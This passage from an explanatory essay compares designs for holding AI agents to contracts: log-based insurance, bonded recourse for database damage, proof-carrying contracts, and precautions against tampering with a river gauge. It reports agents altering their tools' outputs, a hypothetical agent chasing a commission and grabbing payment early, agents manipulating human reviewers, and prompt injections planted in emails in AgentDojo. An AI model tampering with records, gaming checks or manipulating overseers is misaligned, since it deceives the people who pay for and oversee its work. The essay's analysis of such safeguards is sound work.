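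3. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The operator has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs the rule on it.
5. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the operator receives the bond. An operator whose log is missing or altered loses automatically.

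The hashes matter because agents may alter their own records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had changed what their tools reported.

The researchers tested the rules on three sets of simulated tasks, with 709 runs that contained a violation. The system detected at least one violation in 451 of them (63.6%). In many of the others, detection depended on information that existed only in conversation, such as whether a customer had agreed to a change. When the researchers had agents record this information in a structured form, the system detected violations in 566 runs (79.8%). False alarms rose from 20 to 22 of the 298 runs without violations.

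The average combines very different results. More than half of the violations came from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions for the agent in emails and other data. The system caught 93% of the successful attacks there, but the researchers knew each attack's aim and could write a rule against it. The results on the other two sets are probably a better guide to ordinary rule-breaking. On those, the system caught 18% of the violations at first and 59% with structured records.

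79.8% is also the wrong value for p in the river model, because it measures how often the system noticed a violation in an accurate log. With that value, the model would require no bond. Hua and colleagues assume that the operator installs the recording software correctly and that the agent cannot get around it. A contractor who wanted to falsify the gauge could leave the recorder off or send an employee to tamper with the gauge by hand. The insurance therefore suits an honest operator whose agent might misbehave much better than it suits a dishonest operator.

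Even an accurate log records only what passed through the agent's tools. It can show that the agent sent a command to the gauge, but not what the command did or whether the river got cleaner. An operator could also provoke violations in its own sessions and pay itself the reserve before real users filed claims. Hua and colleagues note that this would be publicly visible and that the operator would lose its reputation.

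The system is a working prototype. The researchers ran 16 claims on the live network of Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum. Recording a session cost less than a cent in fees.

### Bonded recourse for side effects

An agent can finish its task and still cause damage on the way, for example by deleting too many rows from a customer's database. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a system called Recourse that repairs what it can of such damage before paying compensation.

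1. The operator registers each type of action with a way to undo it, a formula for the payout and a maximum. It also posts a bond.
2. When the agent acts, software signs a receipt describing the database before and after.
3. If something goes wrong, a recovery program restores what it can, and a further receipt records the remaining loss.
4. The contract calculates the payout from the two receipts. The claim stands unless someone disputes it within a waiting period, as with UMA. Claims with weaker evidence go to arbitrators.

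A claim can be processed automatically only if it is supported by data that anyone can recompute or by a receipt signed by the company that hosts the database. If only the operator's own software signed the receipt, the claim goes to arbitration, because the operator would benefit from understating the damage.

In tests on a simulated database, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that Recourse reduced uncompensated losses by about 50% compared with a system that only checked permissions and tried to undo mistakes. An ordinary escrow company with the same payout rule achieved exactly the same reduction. The blockchain adds a guarantee that the operator cannot withhold the payout or block a dispute, which matters only if the parties don't trust a company to hold the money.

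When the researchers simulated inflated claims that nobody challenged, losses rose to about five times their normal level. They have run the contracts only on a test network. Their trials with realistic databases produced only receipts signed by the operator's own software, so under the researchers' rules those claims would go to arbitration. Handling claims automatically still requires hosting companies that are willing to sign receipts.

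Recourse excludes physical effects, leaks of private data and irreversible payments, because the parties cannot reliably limit or measure such losses in advance. It could pay the town if the contractor's agent damaged a database of pollution readings, but not if the agent damaged the river.

### Proof-carrying contracts

The insurance and the recourse system pay after something has gone wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) aims to prevent violations by requiring a mathematical proof before each action.

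The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all of its tools. Both parties can check the Airlock's software before they sign, using the kind of attestation that Town Crier uses. The contract sets conditions that must always hold and a goal that releases the payment when met. Each tool comes with a description of everything it might do. To act, the agent submits a request with a proof that the conditions will hold whatever the tool does.

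Let s be the situation now, i the agent's request and s′ any situation the tool might produce. D(i, s, s′) means that the tool's description allows this result, and C(s′) means that the result satisfies the contract. The agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

The agent must also prove that the description allows at least one result. Otherwise, a request that the description didn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no result to break the contract. The agent sees only part of the situation, so its proof must cover every situation consistent with what it sees.

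In the researchers' example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent must stay within a budget of €2,000, choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and disclose the passport only to the consulate. The agency earns €300 if the agent succeeds within 30 days.

The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the agent cannot prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. The agent then books another hotel for €900. When it tries to collect the €300 before the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock blocks the payment. The Airlock can do all this without working out the agent's motives. It only has to check the proofs that the agent finds, which is much easier than finding them.

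Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold throughout the job for any agent, including a malicious one, and checked the proof with the proof checker Lean. The theorem assumes that the Airlock works as intended and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. Where the contract needs an opinion, as with the hotel ratings, the parties choose an AI model and its instructions in advance, and the contract treats the model's verdict as true. A proof can therefore establish which rating was recorded, but not whether the hotel deserves it.

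A river contract of this kind could forbid the agent from sending commands to the gauge, and the Airlock would enforce that. But the proof that releases the $100,000 would be based on the gauge's reading, so it would still be valid if an employee had altered the gauge by hand.

### What each design takes from outside

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that an oracle can ensure that data came from a particular source but not that they are correct. None of these designs removes that limit.

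| Design | What it can establish | What it takes from outside | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with an evaluator | The evaluator approved the work | Whether the work is good | Draft standard, some live contracts |
| ERC-8004 validation | A chosen validator gave a score | Whether the score is right | Specification, withdrawn for rework |
| AI judge | The material submitted appears to meet the terms | Whether the material is true | Early experiments |
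| Verifiable Agent Insurance | A logged action broke a fixed rule | An honest recorder, and the action's effects | Prototype on a live network |
| Bonded recourse | The payout that follows from the receipts | Honest receipts | Test network |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Each action keeps to the contract, given the tools' descriptions | The descriptions, readings and expert opinions | Published code and proofs |

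These limits matter less when the work takes place entirely on computers. In Xu's example, an agent submits a proof that it performed a computation, and the contract then pays. That proof is about the work itself, whereas a proof involving a river, a bridge or a patient's recovery can only be about a record.

### Safeguards that need no new technology

The town could do a good deal to protect the record with ordinary precautions. In the basic river example, honest work costs $30,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. A $100,000 job then needs a bond of about $117,000 to remove the financial reason to tamper. The table changes one precaution at a time, and the new values are illustrations rather than estimates.

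| Precaution | Term that changes | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| Put the gauge where it is hard to reach | Cost of tampering rises from $5,000 to $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Draw lots for which of two gauges counts | Chance that tampering changes the result falls from 100% to 50% | None |
| Audit at random | Probability of detection rises from 30% to 40% | $62,500 |
| Hold the payment until checks are finished | Detection now cancels the payment | $117,000 instead of $217,000 |
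| Require an additional measure | Cost of tampering rises to $20,000, but honest success falls to 50% | $100,000 |
| Cap the payment | Payment falls to $60,000 | $103,000 |
| Let a human arbitrator review accusations | False accusations fall from 5% to 1% | $123,000 instead of $152,000 |

The town could keep the measurement out of the contractor's reach by having an independent laboratory run the gauge in a locked building. Drawing lots to choose between the two gauges helps even more in this example, if the contractor can reach only one of them. A contractor who alters that gauge and does no work passes only half the time.

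The draw has to take place after the season. The town and the contractor could each submit a sealed random number at the start, then reveal both numbers and use the sum to choose a site, with a penalty for refusing. Neither could then predict or control the choice. Spreading the possible sites along the river would also discourage gaming, because moving a factory's pipe from one side of the bridge to the other would not improve the reading everywhere. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend withholding the details of oversight from agents.

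**Random audits.** The 40% in the table would result if the town relied only on audits, surveyed the river after half of all passing readings, and had an 80% chance of recognising tampering in each survey. At $8,000 per survey, auditing an honest contractor would cost an average of $2,400 per job, because 60% of the readings would pass and the town would survey half of those. The contractor must not learn whether it will be audited until after it submits the result.

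If a contract pays at once and the town discovers tampering later, the town can recover only the bond. Delaying payment lets the town withhold the payment as well. The delay may also raise the probability of detection because it gives evidence time to appear, as it did after the jumps in the Paris temperature readings.

The town could require a survey of fish as well as a low pollution reading. That would protect something the gauge doesn't measure, and a cheater would have to falsify both results. But the fish might fail to return for reasons unrelated to the contractor, which would lower the honest success rate. If that rate stayed at 60%, the bond would fall to $67,000, but the lower rate cancels most of that reduction.

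Capping the payment hardly changes the necessary bond, because a lower payment reduces the return on honest work almost as much as the return on tampering. The payment also has to stay above $50,000, or honest work would lose money on average. A cap helps more against a contractor whose work has already failed, reducing the necessary bond from $217,000 to $123,000. It also limits what the town can lose. It doesn't limit side bets, because the town doesn't control how much other people stake on the same gauge.

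A human arbitrator who reviewed the evidence before the contractor lost the bond would mainly protect honest contractors. If the false accusation rate were 1% instead of 5%, honest work would earn about $28,200 on average instead of $19,400, before the arbitrator's fee. Arbitration makes sense for one $100,000 job but not for thousands of $5 jobs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that capable agents might also overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers.

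The precautions work better together. With the gauge that costs $25,000 to corrupt and a 40% chance of detection, the required bond falls to $12,500. Deterring a contractor who discovers in the last week that the honest work has failed would still require a bond of $87,500, since they give up nothing by tampering.

### Who bears the cost

Honest contractors pay for much of this. At 10% annual interest, waiting three months for $100,000 costs about $2,500, and the contractor can't use the bond during that time. In Recourse's examples, the operator locks up $10,000 to guarantee a maximum payout of $1,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues also estimate that, at one assumed level of network fees, settling an undisputed claim would cost $278, more than a quarter of the maximum payout.

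Checks also expose private information. Verifiable Agent Insurance keeps its logs off the blockchain, but when a user files a claim, the verifier sees the whole log, which may include the user's emails. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread asked why sponsors could not release payments themselves, which would be faster and more private when nobody disagrees. The standard does allow a sponsor to act as evaluator, but the agent then has no independent party to rely on if the sponsor refuses to release the payment.

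Some honest agents will be penalised by mistake. In one of Hua and colleagues' tests, a user gave an agent his wife's email address and asked it to send her hotel details. The system flagged the message because her address was not on the approved list. At the 7.4% false-alarm rate, an operator with 1,000 violation-free sessions could face 74 unjustified payouts if users claimed every time, and the 1 ETH reserve in the example would cover only ten of them.

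The Airlock can also refuse harmless actions. If a hotel's booking system did not state a limit on fees, the agent could not prove that a booking would stay within the budget, even if the real fee was €5.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous checks can make safer agents slower and more expensive than their competitors. They suggest safety certificates that sponsors would pay more for, but concede that an agent's risks are often hard to estimate before a complex job. Without reliable certificates, a town that chooses the lowest bid may hire the contractor who has spent least on preventing tampering.
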